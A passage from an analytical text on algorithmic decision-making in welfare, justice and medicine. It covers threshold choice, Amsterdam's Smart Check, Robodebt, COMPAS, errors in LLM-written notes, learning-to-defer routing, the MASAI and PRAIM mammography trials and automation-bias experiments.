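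The formula assumes that the score is the probability of overpayment, but the office's score isn't. Every flagged claim scores above 0.6, yet only about 30% of them are overpaid, so the cleaner's score of 0.74 does not mean a 74% chance of overpayment. Before using the formula, the office would have to find out what share of past claims with scores near 0.74 were overpaid.

Buyers may also mistake a measure of accuracy for guidance on the threshold. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a review of tools that predict what defendants will do if released before trial, which reported AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It summarises performance across every possible threshold, so a court can't use it to choose one.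 People must decide separately whether a 35% risk counts as high and whether violent crimes deserve a lower threshold.

Staffing can also determine the threshold. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) proposes setting the threshold by the organisation's priorities and, if that flags more cases than staff can handle, raising it until they can. This is sensible, but a cut in the staff budget then changes how many overpayments the office tolerates. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes another common method, which is to require the model to find at least a certain share of the true cases, regardless of staffing. That share also affects how many people are flagged wrongly. In the benefits office, finding 80% of overpayments means flagging 950 people who were paid correctly.

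### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government made several of these choices deliberately and let outsiders examine them. Such outside scrutiny is unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that there are few independent evaluations of the AI systems in use at public employment and welfare agencies.

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial check, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished joint investigation by journalists. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more of the faulty applications.

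Amsterdam's model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score. The target was whether an application was "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that the city admitted this label was open to subjective interpretation. The model's scores therefore depended partly on the habits of earlier staff.

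The city then had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

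Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last, where Dutch applicants did worse. The city decided to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its developers retrained the model, giving less weight to faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. They did the opposite for sound applications. In tests, most of the gap disappeared.

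If groups differ in how often their applications are faulty, an imperfect model cannot satisfy all the measures of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose which inequality to accept. But reducing an unfair model's bias on one measure does not have to increase it on another, although Lighthouse Reports maintain that it always does.

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, who all approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop, arguing that checking everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin,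 after years of work on it.

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at picking out the applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Some of that reversal could be chance, since it was calculated from the flagged part of a fairly small sample. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain, because the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the old screening.

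The threshold was 0.56, which Lighthouse Reports judges too low. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work. Elkan gives a formula for correcting scores when the real population differs from the training data in this way. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications are investigation-worthy, and nothing else differs, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real chance of about 9%. The caseworkers' 7% is only a rough guide to the true rate, but a threshold near 9% would mean accepting up to ten needless investigations to find one faulty application, which is probably not what the city intended.

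The city described the later steps in much more detail. Its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register sets out how one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would make the final decision, with training against automation bias, but it does not give the threshold. Those employees could correct individual flags, but the number of people they had to look into depended on a threshold they did not set.

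In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thinks the city avoided a decision by treating the old process as neutral. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thinks no adjustment could have made the project legitimate. He asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

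Berkers has a good point about the comparison, because an office should judge a model against what the office would do without it. De Zwart's question is about the target, and better performance in the pilot would not have answered it. A city could use similar data and equally accurate models to look for either unclaimed benefits or faulty applications, but it would treat the same residents very differently depending on which it chose.

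### Robodebt and the missing dates

Even when the target and threshold are sensible, the result depends on the record. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments, caused enormous harm simply by dividing recorded annual income evenly across fortnights.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and receives benefits for the other 13. He truthfully reports no income while on benefits. The tax office's record shows that he earned A$26,000 that year. Robodebt divided annual totals like this by 26, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which he earned nothing. He now appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income, and he receives a demand to repay benefits he was entitled to.

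The A$26,000 is correct and so is the division, but the total does not show when he earned the money, and his benefit depended on that. The method works only for people with steady earnings all year. People without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have steady earnings, particularly students, because the tax year and the academic year do not match, according to an article in Austaxpolicy by an expert who reported to the later inquiry.

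Under the earlier procedure, an officer investigated mismatches and could ask the employer for payslips, which show the dates. The government removed that check and asked claimants to explain mismatches themselves, for periods going back to 2010. If they did not produce the evidence, it relied on the average. The step had needed a person to get information missing from the record, and the government automated it without that information.

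*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that income averaging, as the scheme used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law on assessing income. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called the method "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence. Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

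According to the commission's findings, as reported by LSJ, an Australian law journal, the Department of Social Services repeatedly warned in early 2015, before the scheme began, that averaging might require a change in the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions later rejected income averaging, yet the scheme carried on until 2019. Like the appeals officer in the benefits office, the tribunal could correct individual cases, but the same calculation kept producing new errors.

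### A disputed answer in a parole file

A wrong entry can do damage even when the person it concerns spots it. In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation in prison. His file included a high risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether someone will reoffend. According to the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who wrote about the case in 2017, Rodríguez checked the questionnaire behind the score and found an answer he believed was wrong. The assessor had ticked "yes" to the question of whether Rodríguez appeared to have notable disciplinary issues, although he had not broken a prison rule for about ten years.

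The assessor's answer was a judgement, since somebody has to decide what counts as "notable", but COMPAS treated it as a fact. Rodríguez could not show the board how much the answer had raised his score, because the company that made the program kept the weights as a trade secret. The board could see his score but had no practical way to work out what it would have been with the other answer. Without the weights, nobody can prove that the answer kept him from being released.

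Reviewers who can see other records sometimes notice wrong scores, as call screeners at an American child-welfare agency did. Wrong scores are much harder to notice when everything the reviewer can see comes from the same faulty entry.

### Notes and summaries written by AI

Language models now write part of the record, turning recorded consultations into medical notes and condensing long case files into a page. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that older rules for managing data dealt with information that somebody had collected, and that generated information raises new questions about where it came from and how accurate it is. In a case file, a sentence written by a model can look like one written by a nurse, and the next reader may treat both as observations.

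In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare AI-written notes with the consultation transcripts, sentence by sentence. About 1.5% of the sentences in the notes contained something the transcript did not support, and about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcripts were wrongly left out of the notes. The doctors rated 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment. Omissions were much more numerous, however, because a transcript has far more sentences than a note.

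These rates are low, and better instructions to the model reduced them. Doctors writing notes in a hurry also make mistakes, so we can't conclude from these figures that AI-written notes are worse. But omissions are harder for a later reader to catch. If a note lists a drug the patient has never heard of among her medications, she or her doctor may notice. If it leaves out that she mentioned chest pain, the note can mislead even if every sentence is accurate, and nothing on the page prompts anyone to look for what is missing.

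Sam Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) shows how hard such gaps can be to see. Rickman took real social care records for 617 older people in England, made a copy of each with only the person's gender changed, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men than for women with otherwise identical records, and it described women's health needs less directly. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

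A social worker who received one of the Gemma summaries would have had no reason to doubt it. Rickman found the understatement only by comparing summaries of the same record with the gender changed, and no office has such a pair for a real client. He did not test whether the summaries changed how much care anybody received, and both models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The difference between the two models suggests that an office can reduce the problem by testing several before choosing one, which a reviewer cannot do from a single file.

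The benefits office could have this problem if it used a language model to make up for the missing comment field. The model might condense the cleaner's form to "income rose in March", which is true of the money she received but leaves out the late wages. The reviewer would then have a written account that agreed with the flag because both omitted the same fact.

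## Routing: which cases reach a person

The benefits office routes claims by a single cut-off, so the 8,650 that score 0.6 or less never reach a reviewer. This is a crude way to use reviewers' scarce time, because the cut-off doesn't depend on how good they are or what their time costs. Machine learning researchers have worked on better rules for more than fifty years.

### Abstaining and deferring

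The earliest work, dating to a 1970 analysis by C. K. Chow, let a model decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for declining, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. A later version, selective prediction, can instead fix the share of cases the model answers, such as the 90% it is most confident about. In both versions, whether the model declines depends only on its own confidence, not on whether the person who takes over will do any better.

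*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a learning-to-defer system, in which a classifier predicts the answer and a rejector decides whether the classifier or a human expert should handle the case. If all mistakes are equally bad and there is no penalty for asking the expert, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right about that case.

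Assigning each claim to the model or the reviewer, whichever is more likely to be right, can give a different result from deferring to the reviewer whenever the model is unsure. If the model is 95% likely to be right about a claim and a reviewer with the form in hand is 99% likely to be right, the claim should go to the reviewer. If the model is 60% likely to be right and the reviewer 55%, the software should keep the claim, even though the model is close to guessing.

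The simplest way to build such a system is to train a classifier on cases with known answers, then train a second model on past human decisions to estimate how likely a person is to get each kind of case wrong. For each new case, the software compares the two chances of error and assigns the case to the classifier or a person, whichever is less likely to be wrong. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, point out that the classifier in this design is trained without taking the reviewers' strengths into account. Suppose the office's reviewers are excellent on claims from employees, because they can ring the employer, and poor on claims from self-employed people. A simple classifier trained on all claims may settle on a compromise that suits neither group. If the office trains the classifier and the rejector together, the classifier can specialise in claims from self-employed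 people and leave employees' claims to the reviewers. But the office then has no good model for employees' claims when its reviewers are off sick.

Training the model and the routing rule together is hard. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues study a simple case, where each needs only one straight boundary through the data and a perfect pair of boundaries exists. They prove that even then, no fast algorithm can always find a pair that does appreciably better than guessing, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. They offer a slow exact method and a faster approximate one that did well in their tests.

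Getting the data may be harder still. The developers need cases that have both an ordinary reviewer's decision and a correct answer from an independent source. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest comparing one radiologist's reading with the consensus of three or more others. The benefits office has only its own records, which count every debt that nobody cancelled as a real overpayment, so its reviewers appear to make almost no mistakes. A rejector trained on those records would overestimate the reviewers' accuracy and send them too many claims.

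### When a review is worth its cost

The office also has to weigh one kind of error against the other. Suppose again that a wrongful stop (C_FP) costs 3 and a missed overpayment (C_FN) costs 1, with p as the true probability of overpayment. If the software decides by itself, it takes the cheaper action. If it sends the claim to a person, the office pays for the review and also bears the cost of the reviewer's mistakes. So the software should defer when:

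the smaller of p × C_FN and (1 − p) × C_FP > cost of review + reviewer's expected loss

Suppose a review costs 0.1, measured in missed overpayments, and the reviewer's mistakes cost an average of 0.2 per claim. Sending a claim to a person then costs 0.3 in total. Leaving the claim alone costs less if p, the probability of an overpayment, is below 0.3, and stopping it costs less if p is above 0.9, so the claims in between go to a person. If the reviewer's mistakes cost an average of 0.4 instead, the total rises to 0.5, and only claims with p between 0.5 and about 0.83 go to a person.

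| Chance of overpayment | Expected cost of leaving it alone | Expected cost of stopping it | Reviewer's loss 0.2 | Reviewer's loss 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 2.40 | Software leaves it alone | Software leaves it alone |
| 40% | 0.40 | 1.80 | Person decides | Software leaves it alone |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.20 | Person decides | Person decides |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.45 | Person decides | Software stops it |
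| 95% | 0.95 | 0.15 | Software stops it | Software stops it |

The expected cost of the automatic decision is highest when p is 0.75, where it is 0.75 for either action. If the expected cost of a review, including the reviewer's mistakes, is higher than that, the formula sends no cases to a reviewer.

The rule routes the cleaner's claim according to the share of past claims with scores near her 0.74 that were overpaid. If 40% were overpaid, the rule would send her claim to a person, as the office did. If only 25% were, the software would close the check and she would never get a letter.

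The example also assumes that the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every claim, which is unlikely. A reviewer who has the form can almost always settle a question about late wages, but may do no better than the model at telling whether two people live together as a couple. Learning-to-defer methods therefore estimate the reviewer's errors case by case.

Under the formula, the software stops payments for claims at the top of the scale without anyone examining them, and up to a tenth of those claims could be correct. The formula counts only errors and staff time, so an office that thinks nobody should lose money without a person examining the claim has to add that as a separate rule.

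### Confident errors

The software closes 8,650 claims, of which 100 are overpaid. If each review has a weight of 0.1 and each missed overpayment a weight of 1, reviewing all these claims would add 865 for the reviews and remove at most 100 for missed overpayments. On these weights, the office is right to leave them closed.

That calculation treats the closed claims as all alike, but some may differ. Suppose 200 come from people with a second job that doesn't appear in the payroll data, and 80 of these are overpaid. At 40%, these claims would be worth reviewing if the reviewer could find out about the second job. But the model gives them low scores because nothing in the record sets them apart. Changing the weights doesn't help much, because a deferral rule relies on the model's uncertainty, and its scores for these claims show none.

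A system that learns the right answer only for the questions it passes to people won't discover its mistakes on the others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a language model that passes some questions to human experts. If early results happen to make a certain level of confidence look reliable, the system stops deferring at that level and never gets the evidence that would correct it. The paper's algorithm therefore assumes that each confidence level is less accurate than the results so far suggest, until experts have checked enough cases, which means more deferrals at the start.

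Their mathematics assumes that the experts are always right, an assumption the office can't make. It could still send reviewers a random sample of closed claims. A sample of 500 would contain about six overpayments, so the review would be tedious, but it would give the office some idea of what it is missing.

### Sweden's breast screening trial

The best field evidence on routing comes from breast screening, partly because missed cancers usually come to light later, unlike most missed overpayments. Most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, which finds more cancers than a single reading but takes about twice the work. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need the second reader.

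According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. The radiologists could also use the software to help detect cancers. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

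The trial's main result appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, analysed 105,915 women randomly assigned to the two groups. It counted interval cancers, those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a difference of about 11 women between groups of roughly 53,000.

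The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That upper limit is just below the 20% increase the team had set in advance as the most it would accept, so AI-supported screening counted as non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse.

The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, contrary to AusDoc's headline. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also presented the 12% as an achieved reduction, as did Ignacio Miranda Gómez, the breast radiologist it asked for comment. He was more careful about where the results apply, noting that the trial took place in one country with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

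Screening found 80.5% of all cancers, including interval cancers, in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and this difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be chance. Sensitivity can rise because screening catches dangerous tumours sooner, but also because it finds slow-growing ones that would not have caused symptoms for years, if ever. The second explanation looks less worrying here because sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for the earliest kind, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

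*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 44% reduction in screen reading and 29% more cancers detected at screening in the AI group. Swedish radiologists therefore found at least as many cancers with a little over half the reading, which is a strong result even without the 12%.

A radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, and the routing rule determined only whether a second one did too, so the trial doesn't justify letting the software settle cases by itself. To copy MASAI, the benefits office would have a reviewer read each of the 10,000 claims and a second reviewer read the riskiest tenth. Because the AI group had both routing and help with detection, the trial also can't show the effect of either alone.

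### Germany's safety net

Germany's PRAIM study was much larger and closer to everyday practice, but it was not randomised, as the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women at 12 screening sites.

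That software labelled only the examinations it could classify with confidence. It tagged about 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before reading them. It marked the most suspicious 1.5% for what the study calls a safety net and left the rest unlabelled. Two radiologists still read every examination. They saw the safety net only if they judged a marked examination unsuspicious. The software then displayed an alert that showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. This order limits automation bias because radiologists form their own view before seeing the alert.

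The alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of those cases, of which 204 were cancer. When the study came out, nobody knew how often the radiologists had been right to dismiss the other 1,156 alerts.

Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the software had confidently tagged as normal. To find them, they recalled 1,905 women for further tests, or about 94 women without cancer for each one with it. Even one reading of each examination, at the measured average of 39 seconds, takes nearly 1,700 hours, or about 84 hours per cancer found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against needless alarm and radiologists' time. There may have been more than 20 cancers, because the study did not yet have the follow-up needed to count those that both the software and the radiologists missed.

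Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Reading would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15% compared with the control group, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. But no radiologist worked this way, and the calculation assumes that they would have read the remaining examinations just as well without the easy ones.

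In the actual study, the adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recall rates were about the same. The adjustment was needed because more of the likely cancers ended up in the control group. Some radiologists used the AI-supported software for examinations tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the apparent benefit comes from the statistical correction.

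The correction held up in several checks, but the team had to change its analysis plan to make it, and the authors include staff of Vara, the company that sells the software. Ciurescu and colleagues consider PRAIM separately from the randomised evidence and warn that non-randomised studies show larger and more precise gains, which is what confounding would produce. That is sensible, but MASAI's 29% increase in detection is larger than PRAIM's 17.6%, so PRAIM's estimate isn't implausible. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, on the British GEMINI study, adds that such gains depend on the AI tool and on how a programme builds it into screening.

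### Reviewers may change with the cases they get

The deferral formula treats the reviewer's expected loss as a fixed number that the office can measure once. But deferred cases tend to be hard, so a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary claims will overstate their accuracy on deferred ones. Developers can correct for that by measuring reviewers on cases similar to the deferred ones. Two recent experiments suggest that a person may also judge the same case differently depending on what else the system sends them or whether they are told that the system has abstained.

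*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) first looked at which cases deferral rules send to people. It used a chest X-ray dataset in which the rarer class made up only about 3% of the training examples. When three standard methods deferred 10% of all scans, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class. This makes sense, because a model that has seen few examples of a class will be unsure about it. As a result, reviewers see a very different mix of cases from the one that enters the pipeline.

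The team then tested whether the mix of cases affects people's judgement. They asked members of the public to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", and analysed the answers of 226 of them. One group saw equal numbers of each, another saw 90% smooth galaxies and a third saw 90% non-smooth ones. All the images came from the same two pools, and nobody learned whether their answers were right. People who saw equal numbers sorted 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, compared with 62% for those who saw mostly smooth galaxies. People also sorted non-smooth galaxies less accurately when most of the images were non-smooth.

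This was surprising because earlier research on airport security and mammography had found that people tend to miss whatever is rare. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the two lopsided groups, the longer the run of identical answers, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched. The team found this pattern in an exploratory analysis and does not regard it as conclusive.

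A benefits reviewer who has done the job for a year will know roughly how many flags are wrong, so the effect may be smaller in an office. The opposite could also happen, as it does in airport security. In either case, the routing rule depends on how many mistakes reviewers make, which depends partly on the routing rule. If the office measured reviewers' loss as 0.2 on a balanced set of test claims, but it is really 0.4 on the claims the software defers, the office is sending reviewers many claims that the software would handle better.

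The second experiment tested what happens when a system withholds some of its predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, the chronic lung disease COPD, any combination of these or none, and each condition needs its own treatment. The clinicians decided how to treat three patients without AI and then six with it. About half saw all the AI's predictions. For the others, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

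The results below are for the conditions on which the AI was wrong or would have abstained:

| | No AI | AI's predictions shown | AI's predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions stopped them from causing unnecessary treatment. But the clinicians still left more conditions untreated than they had without AI, as they did when they saw those predictions. Jabbour and colleagues note that in these patients a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

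The clinicians had all ticked a box to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it deferred. They may still have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or they may have concentrated on the conditions that did have one. Clinicians who had used such tools before missed 2 percentage points more conditions than they did without AI, compared with 13 points for those who hadn't. The two groups also differed in age, sex and profession, and the study was too small to compare them properly, so experience may not explain the difference.

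These were online cases, and clinicians may take more care with real patients. On the other hand, the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real system couldn't do that, so it would hide some good advice and show some bad advice. The benefits office could have the same problem if its software checked wages and housing costs separately, flagged the wages and abstained on the housing costs. A reviewer might then assume from the blank that the housing costs were fine.

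### When the queue fills up

Reviewers can only get through so many cases a day. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the condition that keeps a backlog from growing without limit:

cases arriving per day × share sent to a person < number of reviewers × cases each can review per day

Suppose the office receives 500 claims a day and sends 13.5% of them to a person, an average of 67.5 a day. If a proper check takes 20 minutes and each reviewer works on claims for seven hours a day, three reviewers can handle 63. The backlog grows by 4.5 claims a day, which hardly anyone would notice in the first week. After a year of 240 working days, it reaches 1,080 claims, and a claim newly sent for review waits about 17 working days. A fourth reviewer would keep the backlog from building up, although claims would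 still sometimes wait because they don't arrive evenly.

If the office can't hire anyone, it can send fewer claims to its reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* suggests doing this automatically. For each claim, the software produces a set of possible answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate, say 95% of the time. If the set contains only one answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides. When the reviewers have too much to do, the software lowers the rate to, say, 90%. More sets then contain a single answer, so fewer claims go to people, but the software makes more mistakes.

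Another approach is to raise the threshold for deferring a case as the queue grows. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) criticises earlier research on deferral for assigning a fixed penalty to asking a person, when every case sent to a reviewer also delays the cases behind it. Saketos and colleagues work out the best rule when reviews cause such delays. The system should defer a case only if the expected penalty for a wrong automatic answer is greater than the penalty for the review plus the penalty for the extra waiting it will cause, which depends on how many cases are already in the queue. In their simulations, accounting for the queue made a large difference when experts were slow and none when they could clear each case before the next arrived.

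In the benefits office, the cost of a review might be 0.1 on a quiet day and 0.4 when the queue is long. If the reviewer's expected loss is 0.2, claims with p between 0.3 and 0.9 go to a person on the quiet day, but only those between 0.6 and 0.8 do on the busy one. A claimant with an 85% chance of being overpaid would get a human review on the quiet day and lose the payment automatically on the busy one. This may well minimise the total cost, but it would be hard to explain to the claimant. If the office has promised that a person will look at a claim before a payment is stopped, it has to let the claim wait or pay for more staff.

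Reviewers may also ration their own attention. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI output while other work piles up behind it. They use warning signs to decide which items to examine closely, and as the queue grows, a sign must be stronger to justify the delay. The model is theoretical and not based on observing real reviewers, but it describes a reasonable way to behave under pressure. The office's log would show that a person reviewed all 1,350 flagged claims, even if reviewers had opened the form for only a few hundred of them.

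## How a recommendation changes the reviewer's judgement

Suppose the benefits office has improved its screen so that the cleaner's form, with her comment about the late wages, is one click away. The reviewer still reads "probable overpayment, March income" first, and that label can affect the decision even if the reviewer has time to open the form.

People who see an answer first tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. They also search less, or look mainly for evidence that confirms the answer. A reviewer who starts from the claim alone might ask what the cleaner earned each month, while one who starts from the label is more likely to check whether the March total is over the limit, find that it is, and stop.

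The label also doesn't show how likely a flag is to be right. About 30% of the office's flags are right, so the odds that a flagged claim is overpaid are 400 to 950, or about 0.42 to 1. If comments about late wages are ten times as common among the wrong flags as among the right ones, a reviewer who finds such a comment should divide the odds by ten. That gives 0.042 to 1, or a 4% chance of overpayment, and the reviewer should dismiss the flag. But a reviewer who takes "probable" to mean 90% starts from odds of 9 to 1, and dividing by ten gives 0.9 to 1, or 47%. That reviewer may demand money from someone who almost certainly doesn't owe it, even after opening the form and weighing the comment correctly.

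Following a recommendation is sensible if the system is right more often than the reviewer and the reviewer knows nothing that the system doesn't. It is automation bias only if the reviewer had evidence against the recommendation. Both cases look the same in a log, so researchers study the difference by giving people advice that the researchers know is wrong.

### Errors of commission and omission

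An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the reviewer reads the cleaner's comment and still confirms the debt. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not point it out. For example, the reviewer might check the March income carefully but overlook an out-of-date rent figure on the same form because the software did not flag it. The clinicians who left conditions untreated when an AI system abstained may have made this kind of error.

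Offices find out about errors of commission more easily than errors of omission. The cleaner receives a letter and can appeal, but a claimant gets no letter about a rent figure that nobody noticed. Warning reviewers to check every flag carefully doesn't help with omissions, because there is no flag to check. In most experiments, researchers plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it, so they know more about errors of commission.

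### Independent and deferential reviewers

Suppose the office could hire one of two teams to review its 1,350 flags. The independent team upholds 90% of the right flags and dismisses 80% of the wrong ones. The deferential team upholds 97% of the right flags but dismisses only 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Independent reviewers | Deferential reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags upheld, out of 400 | 360 | 388 |
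| Wrong flags upheld, out of 950 | 190 | 665 |
| Payments stopped | 550 | 1,053 |
| Share of stopped payments that were overpaid | 65% | 37% |

The deferential team catches 28 more overpayments but wrongly stops 475 more payments, about 17 for each extra overpayment it catches. If the office tested its reviewers only on real overpayments, the deferential team would look better.

The choice of team can also determine whether the model is worth using. An office that flagged nothing would make 500 errors, all of them missed overpayments. With the model and independent reviewers, it makes 330: 190 wrongful stops, 40 overpayments that the reviewers let through and 100 that the model never flagged. With deferential reviewers, it makes 777. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the model therefore helps an office with independent reviewers and harms one with deferential reviewers. If a wrongful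 stop is three times as bad as a missed overpayment, the model harms even the office with independent reviewers, because the weighted total is 710, compared with 500 for flagging nothing.

### Doctors with wrong advice

The percentages for the two teams are invented, but some doctors have done worse than the deferential team. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked. The researchers gave them a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but the researchers had chosen themselves. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

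Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each drop comes from losing the help of a right suggestion rather than from being misled by a wrong one. But it is hard to believe that inexperienced readers would have rated only 20% correctly with no suggestion, so the wrong suggestions probably did some harm too.

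These radiologists had no special training in AI and saw a suggestion every time. Qazi and colleagues changed both conditions in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

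Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the quality of the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If those errors did no harm in the other three cases, the effect in the cases with errors was about twice as large as the averages show.

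About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so making the advice optional didn't prevent the harm. The course didn't prevent it either, but the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm, because every participant had taken it.

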